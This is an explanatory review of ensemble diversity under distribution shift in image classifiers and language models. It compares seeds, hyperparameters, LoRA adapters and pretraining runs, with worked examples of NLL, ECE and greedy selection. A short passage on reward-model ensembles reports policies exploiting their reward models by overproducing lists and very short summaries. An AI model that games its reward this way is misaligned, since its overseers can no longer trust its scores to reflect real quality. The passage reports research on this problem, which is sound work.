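# Random seeds, hyperparameters, architectures and pretrained backbones as sources of ensemble diversity under distribution shift

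## What can differ between the members of an ensemble, and why might it matter on shifted data?

In machine learning, an ensemble combines the predictions of several trained models into one. With neural networks that classify images, the usual recipe is an average. Each network, called a member of the ensemble, takes an image and outputs a probability for every class, and the ensemble's output is the mean of those probabilities, class by class. For M members f₁, …, f_M and an image x:

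f̄(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)] / M

If one network gives cat 0.7 and dog 0.3, and another gives cat 0.2 and dog 0.8, the ensemble gives cat 0.45 and dog 0.55, and so predicts dog.

Ensembles tend to be more accurate and less overconfident than their individual members. Identical members bring neither benefit, because averaging five identical predictions gives the same prediction and takes five times the compute. Members can be made to differ in several ways.

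### Four sources of difference

The members of an ensemble can differ in as little as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Two training runs with different seeds therefore produce different networks. An ensemble whose members differ only in their seed is called a deep ensemble, or seed ensemble, and is the standard baseline in this literature.

Members of a hyperparameter ensemble share an architecture but differ in hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training starts. Examples include the learning rate, the weight decay (how strongly training penalises large weights) and the dropout rate (how often training switches units off at random). Members can also differ in architecture. A ResNet is a convolutional network, built from small filters that slide over the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and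 relates them to one another by a mechanism called attention. Ensembles that mix architectures or training methods are called heterogeneous.

The last source of diversity is the pretrained backbone, a network already trained on a large dataset. Instead of starting from random weights, engineers often fine-tune a backbone or build a classifier on its features. Two members can therefore differ in the data their backbones were trained on. One may use a backbone trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and another may use one from CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanies them.

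Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, classed 82 ImageNet models by how far their training departed from that of an ordinary ResNet-50. From smallest departure to largest, the classes are a new initialisation, new hyperparameters, a new architecture, a new training objective (which they call a framework), and a new and larger dataset. More than one of these can change at once. Someone who changes the architecture may well retune the hyperparameters for it, so a difference between architectures can also reflect other changes in training, and a model like CLIP changes both the objective and the data. The classes also vary widely in size, with 51 models in the hyperparameter class and two in the framework class.

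### What counts as shifted data

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data and were gathered in the same way. In shifted data, the classes stay the same but the images change.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created shifted images by applying 15 kinds of algorithmic corruption to ImageNet's validation set. The corruptions include low-light grain, frosted glass, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, so the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train on the corruptions, and their score measures a classifier's average performance on corruptions that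 were not adversarially tailored to it.

Accuracy on ImageNet-C varies greatly with corruption severity, and a single "ImageNet-C accuracy" averages over the severity levels. For a seed ensemble, *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) reports 73.1% accuracy at severity 1, 66.6% at severity 2, 60.4% at severity 3, 49.5% at severity 4 and 36.0% at severity 5.

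Distribution shift can also occur when the images are undamaged. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and paid workers to label them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of models hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, since the most heavily tuned models would then have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues also recovered the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. They conclude that the new images were unintentionally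 slightly harder.

Datasets such as CINIC-10 fall between these two cases. CINIC-10 has CIFAR-10's classes but draws images from ImageNet, and *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) classes it as an alternative benchmark.

### Accuracy, NLL and ECE

Accuracy is the share of images for which the network assigns the highest probability to the correct class. It ignores the size of that probability, which the other two common metrics take into account.

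Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, averaged over the test set. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, 0.3 gives 1.204, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of the total.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. One sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of the predicted class, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

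ECE = Σ over bins (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Suppose 200 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.95, and 150 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20, so the bin adds 0.04 to the ECE. A low ECE alone doesn't show that a classifier is good. A network that gave every class 10% on every CIFAR-10 image would have an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 10%.

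*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports all three metrics for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on clean images and on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5.

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, clean | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 |
| Seed ensemble of four, clean | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 |
| Single network, severity 5 | 55.8% | 2.545 | 0.323 |
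| Seed ensemble of four, severity 5 | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.206 |

Whether ensembles help under shift depends a good deal on the metric. On corrupted images, the ensemble is less than two points more accurate than the single network, but its NLL is a third lower. Its ECE is also lower, but still about six times that of a single network on clean images.

### Why averaging lowers the loss

The NLL column has an exact explanation. Let p₁, …, p_M be the probabilities that the members give to the true class of one image. The ensemble's loss is minus the log of their arithmetic mean. The members' average loss is

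−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_M)/M = −ln (p₁ × … × p_M)^(1/M)

which is minus the log of their geometric mean. Subtract one from the other:

average member loss − ensemble loss = ln (arithmetic mean / geometric mean)

An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, so the right-hand side is never negative. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove the identity for averaged probabilities. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, call the difference the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality for convex functions, and use it as their measure of diversity:

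ensemble loss = average member loss − Jensen gap

If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their log losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.6, for a loss of 0.511. The difference between these two losses, 0.144, is the Jensen gap.

This comparison is with the average member. The better member here has a loss of 0.105, far below the ensemble's 0.511, so using it alone would be better if we knew in advance which network to trust.

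A bigger gap can also accompany a worse ensemble. If the weaker member gives the true class 0.1 instead of 0.3, the gap grows from 0.144 to 0.511, but the ensemble's loss also grows, from 0.511 to 0.693, because the average member's loss rises by more than the gap does. Diversity is a gain only at a given level of member quality, which is easy to forget when a paper reports diversity by itself.

If we use the single network in the CIFAR-10 figures as a stand-in for the average member, the identity gives a gap of about 0.09 on clean images and 0.86 at severity 5. The gap grew about tenfold, but so did the average loss, and averaging removed roughly a third of that loss in both cases. In this example, the members diverge much more on corrupted images, roughly in proportion to the increase in their average loss.

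The gap has a simpler form for some losses, such as the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). Abe and colleagues show that the Brier gap is exactly the variance of the members' predictions, which can be computed without labels. The NLL gap requires labels because it depends only on the probabilities that members give the true class. If two members give the true class the same probability, their NLL gap is zero, even if they spread the rest over quite different wrong classes.

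The identity guarantees nothing about accuracy. Suppose three members face a two-class problem and give the true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1. Two of the three are right, but the average is 0.4, so the ensemble is wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that, whatever rule combines the members, the effect of diversity on the error rate depends on the labels. The identity does not apply to ECE either, because ECE compares averages over bins rather than measuring a loss on each image. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists diversity and calibration under shift among the open research directions.

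### Correlated errors and shared errors

The Jensen gap describes an ensemble that someone has already trained and tested. For deciding what to train, a formula from elementary statistics is more use. Treat a member's error on a given input as a random quantity, one that would come out differently if the training started over. Suppose each of M members has error variance s², and any two have errors with correlation r. The variance of their sum contains M terms of s² and M(M − 1) terms of r·s². Dividing by M² gives

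variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/M)

Some invented values, in units of s²:

| Members (M) | r = 0.6 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Averaging five members with correlation 0.6 leaves a variance of 0.68s², compared with 0.44s² at correlation 0.3. Adding members to the more correlated ensemble cannot close this gap, because M divides only the uncorrelated part of the variance. Even with infinitely many members, the variance at r = 0.6 is 0.6s², which is higher than the 0.53s² from three members at r = 0.3. This is the basic argument for varying more than the random seed.

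This comparison assumes that the error variance s² stays the same. If the less correlated members also have error variance more than about 55% higher, five of them do worse than the five correlated ones. The correlation r can also change with the data, so a value measured on clean photographs may not hold on snowy ones.

Variance is also only part of the error. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, split the expected squared error on shifted data as

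bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M

Covariance here is r·s², so the last two terms are the formula above. (The paper mainly studies averaging the members' weights, which adds a term that is absent when averaging predictions.) Bias is the error that would remain after averaging every network the training procedure could produce. All the members share it, so increasing M does not reduce it.

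Whether bias or variance grows depends on the shift. When the images change but the correct labels do not, as with corruption, Ramé and colleagues find that variance grows with the distance between test and training images. Their derivation assumes very wide networks and training examples that barely interact, but the intuition is simple. Fitting the training data does little to constrain predictions far from it, so different runs disagree more there and averaging removes more variance. When the relation between image and label changes, bias dominates. In ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, colour correlates with the label during training, and the correlation reverses at test time. Members that have all learned to rely on colour fail together, so adding more of them does not help.

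Mixing different kinds of network may avoid part of this problem. Wood and colleagues show that when members come from a single family and differ only by chance, the ensemble's bias equals the average member's bias, whereas sufficiently different families have different systematic errors that partly cancel. Their proof uses a combination rule matched to the loss, which for squared error is the ordinary average. If one architecture typically puts a probability 0.2 too low and another puts it 0.1 too high, their average is only 0.05 too low, whereas averaging over seeds of the first architecture would still leave it about 0.2 too low. The division between bias and variance depends partly on what is counted as random, however. Ramé and colleagues treat the choice of hyperparameters as random too, so the differences it causes appear in their variance term.

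### Different training, different predictions

Both formulas depend only on the members' predictions, not on how the members came to differ, and networks trained differently need not predict differently. Reordering a network's hidden units makes its weights look entirely different but leaves every prediction the same. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) give a less trivial example in *Deep Ensembles*. They sampled new networks from the neighbourhood of a trained one, and the predictions stayed close to the original's, although the weights often moved a long way.

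In one test, the four members of a BatchEnsemble, a lightweight substitute for a seed ensemble, behaved almost like a single network. The members share one set of weights, and each rescales them with a few small vectors of its own. Zamyatin and colleagues measured how far members' predictions diverge, using the entropy (spread) of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, this was 0.008 for BatchEnsemble and 0.176 for the seed ensemble, and BatchEnsemble's accuracy was 54.7%, no better than a single network's. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported stronger results with larger networks trained for longer, so this finding may not hold at every scale.

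Predictive diversity is therefore measured on the outputs. Besides the Jensen gap, three measures are common in comparisons of ensembles. Two of them are easiest to tell apart on an invented test set of 100 images. Networks A and B are both right on 70 images, only A is right on 12, only B is right on 8, and both are wrong on 10, with different wrong answers on 6 of those 10.

Disagreement is the share of images on which the predicted classes differ, here 12 + 8 + 6 = 26%. Inaccurate networks can disagree more, because their wrong answers can differ, so Fort and colleagues divide disagreement by the error rate. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (Zaidi, Zela and colleagues, 2020) averages disagreement over all pairs of members and divides it by the members' average error. A is wrong on 18% of images and B on 22%, so their average error is 20% and their normalised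 disagreement is 26/20 = 1.3.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues use error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of two networks gets right, which is 20% here. It excludes the 6 images on which both networks are wrong in different ways. These 20 images matter because the ensemble could be right or wrong on them. When both networks are right, their average is also right, and when both are wrong, it is usually wrong. When only one is right, the average tends to follow the more confident network. If the more confident network is correct on 14 of the 20 images, the ensemble scores 84%, better than A's 82%. If it is correct on only 10, the ensemble scores 80%, worse than A alone.

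Oracle NLL instead uses probabilities: it is the loss one would get by picking, for each image, the member that gives the true class the highest probability. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the oracle NLL is 0.105, the average member's loss is 0.655, and the ensemble's loss is 0.511. Zaidi and colleagues prove that the ensemble's loss always lies between the other two. Nobody can deploy an oracle, since choosing the member requires knowing the true class. A low oracle NLL suggests that some members do well on images where others do badly, but it also falls when every member improves, so it is hard to interpret without the average member's loss.

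## How different are networks that differ only in their random seed?

How much the networks differ depends mostly on whether they train from scratch or start from the same pretrained backbone. When they train from scratch, the seed sets all the initial weights, and networks with different seeds make noticeably different mistakes. When they share a pretrained backbone, the seed controls only the order of the fine-tuning data and the initial values of any small part added to the backbone. These networks usually make similar predictions, though there are exceptions, including at least one large one.

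### Members trained from scratch

Fort and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared snapshots from a single training run with the final networks of separate runs that started from different initial weights. The snapshots had similar weights and gave mostly the same labels. The networks from separate runs had weight vectors at right angles to each other and disagreed far more often, although they reached about the same accuracy.

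We know that separate runs learn different functions because their predictions disagree, not because their weight vectors are at right angles. Networks with equal loss can be different classifiers even when a path of low loss connects them. Earlier work had found that such a curved path often exists between two separately trained networks, which might suggest that the two are one broad solution. Fort and colleagues built these paths and found that the predictions changed along them while accuracy stayed nearly constant.

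Fort and colleagues also plot each network's accuracy against its normalised disagreement with a reference network. On this diversity-accuracy plane they draw two idealised curves. Let the reference have accuracy a\*, the second network accuracy a, and let there be C classes. If the two networks err independently, they disagree on a share of images equal to

a\*(1 − a) + a(1 − a\*) + (1 − a\*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

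The first two terms cover images that only one network gets right. The last covers images that both get wrong in different ways. The lower curve describes a fake second member: copy the reference's answers and change a random fraction of them. Its disagreement is

(C − 1)(a\* − a)/(C·a\* − 1)

If two networks were each 90% accurate on a ten-class task and made independent errors, they would disagree on 18.9% of images. Dividing by the error rate gives a normalised disagreement of 1.89. The fake member can disagree with the reference only by losing accuracy. When it disagrees on 5.6% of images, its accuracy has fallen to 85% and its normalised disagreement is 0.375.

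Fort and colleagues found that separately initialised networks disagreed in their predictions much more than any networks sampled from the neighbourhood of one trained network, whether by random steps, by dropout or by fitting a Gaussian distribution to its recent weights. The gap was wider on harder datasets and with stronger networks. But separately initialised networks still disagreed less than they would if their errors were independent. They make many of the same mistakes, so other sources of diversity could do better.

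The gap in diversity between separate runs and neighbouring networks also grew under shift. For each method, Fort and colleagues drew five networks and measured how far their predictions diverged from the five-network average. Separate runs diverged most, and their lead was larger on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes, the divergence was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for snapshots of one run and 0.034 for the narrowest of the sampling methods. No answer is correct on those images, so these figures indicate how much doubt an average would express rather than how accurate it would be.

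*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large benchmark of methods for estimating uncertainty that measured accuracy and calibration as the test data moved away from the training data. Seed ensembles tended to beat approximate Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution over a network's weights, and their advantage was clearest under shift. Fort and colleagues suggest that this is because the popular Bayesian approximations explore the area around one solution, whereas an ensemble averages several. The benchmark made seed ensembles a baseline for later methods, but it did not compare them with ensembles whose members also differ in architecture or pretraining.

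### Initial weights or data order?

Fort and colleagues varied the initial weights and the data order separately. Both made predictions more diverse, but the initial weights mattered more. Data order had a larger effect at higher learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further. On a GPU, even two runs with the same initial weights and the same batches gave somewhat different predictions, presumably because the GPU's parallel arithmetic is not exactly repeatable. On Google's TPU chips, such runs produced identical networks.

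Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, got the opposite ranking. They trained language models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, passing over the text 16 times, and built ensembles whose members differed in initial weights, in data order or in both. Either source alone gave most of the benefit of varying both, and data order gave slightly more. A single model's loss varied about equally from run to run in each case:

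| Varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

Five runs per row are too few to rank the rows. Still, if the two sources contributed independently, varying both should give about 0.0105, and the measured value is lower. This fits a view that Kim and colleagues take from earlier work, that training from scratch is so unstable that one small disturbance produces most of the possible variation and a second adds little.

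The two results conflict less than they seem to. Fort and colleagues measured how much small image classifiers disagree, and Kim and colleagues measured the loss of an ensemble of language models on text like the training text. The experiments also differ in architecture, learning rate and number of passes over the data, any of which could reverse a close ranking. Neither experiment separates the two sources on shifted data. The question hardly matters for someone training an ensemble from scratch, since varying both takes no extra compute.

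The gains were large by the standards of the field. Kim and colleagues found that the part of the loss that ensembling can remove shrank roughly in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of members, as the variance formula predicts when every pair of members has the same error correlation. They estimated that a single model of unlimited size, trained on the same text, would reach a loss of 3.43, and that an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter members would reach 3.34. Three of these members were enough to get below 3.43.

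### Members fine-tuned from one backbone

Retraining a large backbone takes a lot of compute, so engineers often leave its weights fixed and train a small addition. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each adapted weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where A and B are thin matrices with few entries. Training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so every ensemble member initially computes the same function as the backbone, whatever its seed.

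Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, measured the differences between 15 such adapters that varied only in seed. They adapted a multimodal model of about 30 billion parameters to predict activity in 1,000 brain regions, recorded by fMRI while four people watched the television series *Friends*. For each pair of adapters, they compared the changes each had made to the backbone, first in the weights and then at successive stages of the computation.

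| Where the two changes are compared | Mean agreement between seeds (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0.026 |
| Output of a single adapted module | 0.151 |
| Features after one layer | 0.355 |
| Features after sixteen layers | 0.595 |
| Features at the layer used for prediction | 0.860 |
| Predictions | 0.934 |

The adapters responded to real inputs in almost the same way, even though their weight updates were unrelated. The low figure in the first row follows from how LoRA works. The update BA can only act along the directions in A, which start out random and change little in training, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

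Ying and colleagues found that each adapter's prediction departed from the consensus by about a tenth of its size. This departure had a correlation of −0.003 with the actual brain activity and is therefore noise. A tenth in size is about 1% in variance, so by a rough calculation, averaging over any number of seeds would raise the correlation between predicted and measured activity only from 0.326 to about 0.328. Replacing the readout, the component that turns the backbone's features into predictions, raised a single model's correlation to 0.331. In their tests, pools of members that differed only in seed stopped improving at around 12 members, while adding a member with a different readout or backbone still helped.

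Changing the training data produced no more diversity than changing the seed. When Ying and colleagues dropped whole stimuli so that two members shared 44% of their training material instead of 99%, the correlation between their errors barely changed.

Ying and colleagues also scored their ensembles on films unlike the training series, where the correlation rose from 0.228 for their best single model to 0.248 for an ensemble of 261 models. Those models differ in seeds, settings, readouts and backbones, so the gain can't be attributed to seeds. Predicting brain activity is also quite different from classifying images. However, the adapters converge because they share a backbone and training targets, which is not specific to brain data.

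### Why a shared start leaves the seed less to change

A fine-tuned member's output is the backbone's output plus a change made by fine-tuning. The backbone's output is the same for every member, so its errors are bias, which averaging cannot remove. Only the change can vary with the seed. On data like the fine-tuning data, even the change can vary only a little, because all the members learned to fit the same labels from the same features.

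Averaging the members' weights is a simple test of how close together they are. Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of language models they had pretrained separately, and the resulting model performed close to chance on standard benchmarks. When they averaged models that had continued training from one shared pretrained model, the result slightly outperformed the ensemble of predictions. A common explanation is that models with a shared pretrained starting point stay within one basin, a connected region of low loss, while separate pretraining runs end in different basins.

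The argument is less clear-cut on shifted data, because the fine-tuning labels provide little information about inputs far from the fine-tuning data. There is evidence for two possible outcomes. Fine-tuning might barely affect the output on these inputs, so the members all behave as the backbone would have and make the same mistakes. Or it might change the output in ways the labels don't constrain, so members that agreed on familiar data disagree here.

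### Which kind of randomness matters in fine-tuning

Saxena and colleagues (2024) came to this question in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* by trying to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels. Across many networks, accuracy on shifted data is often close to linear in in-distribution accuracy when both are plotted on a suitable scale. Earlier work had found that, for networks trained from scratch, the agreement between pairs of networks follows the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so it can stand in for accuracy.

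The method works only if members disagree enough. Suppose the line maps an in-distribution accuracy of 90% to a shifted accuracy of 60%. Then two networks that agree on 90% of ordinary images should agree on about 60% of shifted ones. If they still agree on 85%, they are making many of the same mistakes, and the estimate of shifted accuracy will be far too high.

Saxena and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial values of the final linear layer (the head), the order of the training data, or which random 10% of the data each member saw. For images, they trained only a linear head on fixed CLIP features. For text, they fine-tuned all the weights of two small language models at a low learning rate. The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated performance on shifted data.

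| Varied between members | CIFAR-10-C | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | SNLI (sentence inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Data order | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Data subset | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only random heads reliably gave the right pattern. Members that differed in data order or data subset agreed nearly as often on shifted data as on ordinary data. All three sources of randomness work for networks trained from scratch for many passes. Full fine-tuning falls in between. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the source matters less as the members' weights move further from the backbone's.

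The random starting point of a linear head affects the result even though fitting the head is a convex problem, in which every start would lead to much the same fit after enough steps. A likely reason is that training moves the head only along directions in which the training features vary, so the random starting values remain in directions where the features hardly vary. The features of ordinary test images also have only small components in those directions, so the ensemble members agree on these images. Corrupted images may have larger components there, in which case the leftover starting values make the members disagree. Saxena and colleagues offer no theory of their own for the effect.

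If that is right, the disagreement between random heads is partly noise where the training data did not constrain them. This noise makes agreement a good gauge of accuracy, but these experiments did not measure whether it also makes the averaged prediction more accurate. It may also explain part of the difference from the brain-encoding result, because Ying and colleagues solved for their linear readout exactly after training, which would remove most of the noise left by a random head.

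### Seeds before pretraining and seeds after it

The most direct comparison of the two cases comes from language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of the first kind share a pretraining run and differ only in fine-tuning seed, while members of the second kind come from five different pretraining runs.

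The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary validation data. At the largest size, on a task of judging summaries, their accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Distribution shift arose when the models were used to select summaries. When a system generates 64 summaries and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, it tends to pick summaries that are scored too high and are unlike typical training examples. Eisenstein and colleagues recorded how often two reward models picked the same summary out of 64, and how often the chosen summary beat one from the unassisted system, according to a larger reward model.

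| Model size (parameters) | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, separate pretraining | Win rate, single model | Win rate, five fine-tuning seeds | Win rate, five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Models that share a pretraining run are much more likely to be misled by the same summary than models from different runs, though at the largest size they still differ more often than not. At every size, varying only the fine-tuning seed gave roughly 40% of the gain from varying the pretraining seed.

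The design has a wrinkle. The pretraining seed also determined which part of a very large text collection each model saw, because no run got through all of it. A different pretraining seed therefore means different initial weights and a different sample of text from the same source. The experiment shows what a shared pretraining run costs in diversity, but it cannot say which of the two ingredients matters. (How much more members gain when their pretraining differs in kind is the subject of a later section.)

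The result also varied with the task and the judge. The judge in the table was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may make some of the same errors. With an independent language model as judge, the ensemble with separate pretraining was still clearly better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on a dialogue task. They also differed little on a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, probably because every reward model could be exploited in the same way, by writing very short summaries.

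Some errors remained even in the ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue system to score highly with one of these ensembles, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Several members overrated lists, so the ensemble's average did too. This shift is harsher than fog or snow on a photograph because training pushes the system toward answers that the ensemble overrates.

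### Tests on shifted data from 2026

Recent work is mostly about LoRA members on a shared backbone, and much of it is aimed at making them less alike. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of language-model policies as adapters on one shared model, and gives each member its own random weighting of the training examples (a form of bootstrapping). Without this weighting, the members differed only in the random values in A, and the ensemble was clearly less diverse. Raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 also made predictions diverge more. Ying and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither data subsets nor rank produced much diversity. But the settings differ greatly, since the policies in *POETS* keep learning from their own results, so small differences can compound, whereas the brain-encoding adapters all fit one fixed dataset.

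*ST-LoRA* (2026) labels every pixel in photographs of crops (segmentation) and tests under shifts such as changes in brightness and contrast. Varying the data augmentation between members, as well as the optimisation, made predictions more robust and better calibrated under shift. As the shift grew more severe, the LoRA ensemble kept a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than an ensemble of fully trained networks, with a 3–5% reduction in the usual measure of segmentation quality. This supports giving LoRA members another source of difference, but it isn't evidence that varying the seed is enough.

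The exception mentioned at the start comes from *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), which tests a vision-language model that answers questions about chest X-rays. The accuracy of five LoRA adapters that differed only in seed ranged from 77.6% to 87.2% on questions about the dataset they had trained on, and from 52% to 92% on X-rays from another source. So seeds can matter a great deal after fine-tuning, and in this case most of the difference appeared only under shift.

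The differences between the five adapters did not make their ensemble better on unfamiliar data. Averaging their probabilities gave 85.7% on the familiar dataset, against 80.6% for the single adapter used for comparison. On the unfamiliar dataset, the average scored 72.6%, against 91.4% for the single adapter and 78.7% for the model with no fine-tuning. The single adapter was close to the best of the five, so the average looks worse than it would beside a typical member. But the ensemble still failed, because it did worse than the model with no fine-tuning. Some members had become bad at the unfamiliar data, and their scores on the familiar data did little to predict this.

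## Does varying the training hyperparameters add anything to varying the seed?

Varying the hyperparameters as well as the seed usually helps on ordinary test images, though how much depends on the dataset and the network. Fewer tests have used shifted images, and their results are mixed. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) ran the main experiment in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, varying hyperparameters and seeds separately and together.

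### A grid of seeds and settings

Networks that share one architecture can be arranged in a grid, with a different hyperparameter setting for each column and different initial weights for each row. A seed ensemble takes all its members from one column. An ensemble from one row has members with different settings but the same initial weights. Wenzel and colleagues' hyper-deep ensemble can take members from anywhere in the grid, so it includes both of these as special cases.

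Filling the whole grid is expensive. With 50 settings and five seeds, it would take 250 training runs. To build an ensemble of K members more cheaply, Wenzel and colleagues do the following:

1. Draw settings at random, say 50 of them, and train one network with each.
2. Use greedy selection to pick up to K of these networks that work well together.
3. Train each of the chosen settings again from K different random initialisations.
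4. Run greedy selection again, this time on the networks from step 3.

For K = 5, step 3 calls for 25 networks, but five of them already exist from step 1, so the total is 70.

### How greedy selection works

The selection algorithm comes from Caruana and colleagues (2004). It starts with an empty ensemble. At each step it tries adding each network in the pool in turn, computes the resulting ensemble's NLL on validation images, and keeps the addition with the lowest NLL. It stops when no addition lowers the NLL or when the ensemble has K different members. The same network can enter more than once, which gives it more weight in the average.

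Here is an invented pool of three networks, with the probability that each gives to the true class of three validation images:

| Network | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.595 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.646 |

The selection then goes like this:

| Step | NLL after adding A | After adding B | After adding C | Choice |
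|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.595 | 0.646 | A |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.572 | 0.511 | C |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.538 | A again |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.516 | 0.511 | None, so stop |

The final ensemble is two-thirds A and one-third C. B is better than C on its own, but greedy selection never adds it because it does badly on the same image as A. Taking the two best networks, A and B, would give an NLL of 0.572, which is worse than A alone. When Wenzel and colleagues compared the two rules on real networks, greedy selection gave more accurate ensembles than taking the best individual networks.

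The validation images come from the training distribution, so the algorithm favours networks that complement each other on ordinary images but may not do so on foggy ones.

### Results on ordinary test images

Wenzel and colleagues first used two small networks, a perceptron with two hidden layers and a small convolutional network called LeNet. They trained them on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The settings they varied were the dropout rate and the strength of several weight penalties. The seed ensembles used the best single setting from the random search. These are the results for three members:

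| Accuracy and NLL | Seeds only (column) | Settings only (row) | Both (hyper-deep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, CIFAR-100 | 28.9%, 2.969 | 28.7%, 2.943 | 29.1%, 2.953 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 42.1%, 2.334 | 43.9%, 2.259 | 45.2%, 2.211 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 88.9%, 0.319 | 89.3%, 0.312 | 89.5%, 0.310 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 92.0%, 0.226 | 92.4%, 0.219 | 92.6%, 0.216 |

Rows tend to beat columns, and the combination has the best accuracy in all four cases. Most of the differences are small, but in paired tests across all the runs, hyper-deep ensembles were significantly better than seed ensembles on accuracy and NLL. The difference in ECE was not significant.

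A row probably does so well, even though all its members start from the same weights, because a different setting is enough to lead training to a different solution. Kim and colleagues' language-model results are consistent with this, since a single source of randomness gave most of the benefit of two. If so, a row already has much of the diversity of a column, plus the effect of the different settings.

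This would also explain why step 3 of the algorithm mattered little. Wenzel and colleagues compared hyper-deep ensembles, which needed 70 networks in total, with greedy selection from 70 networks, all from random search. Ensembles of three LeNets reached accuracies of 45.2% and 45.1%, respectively, on CIFAR-100. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that one can skip the retraining if the initial search is large enough.

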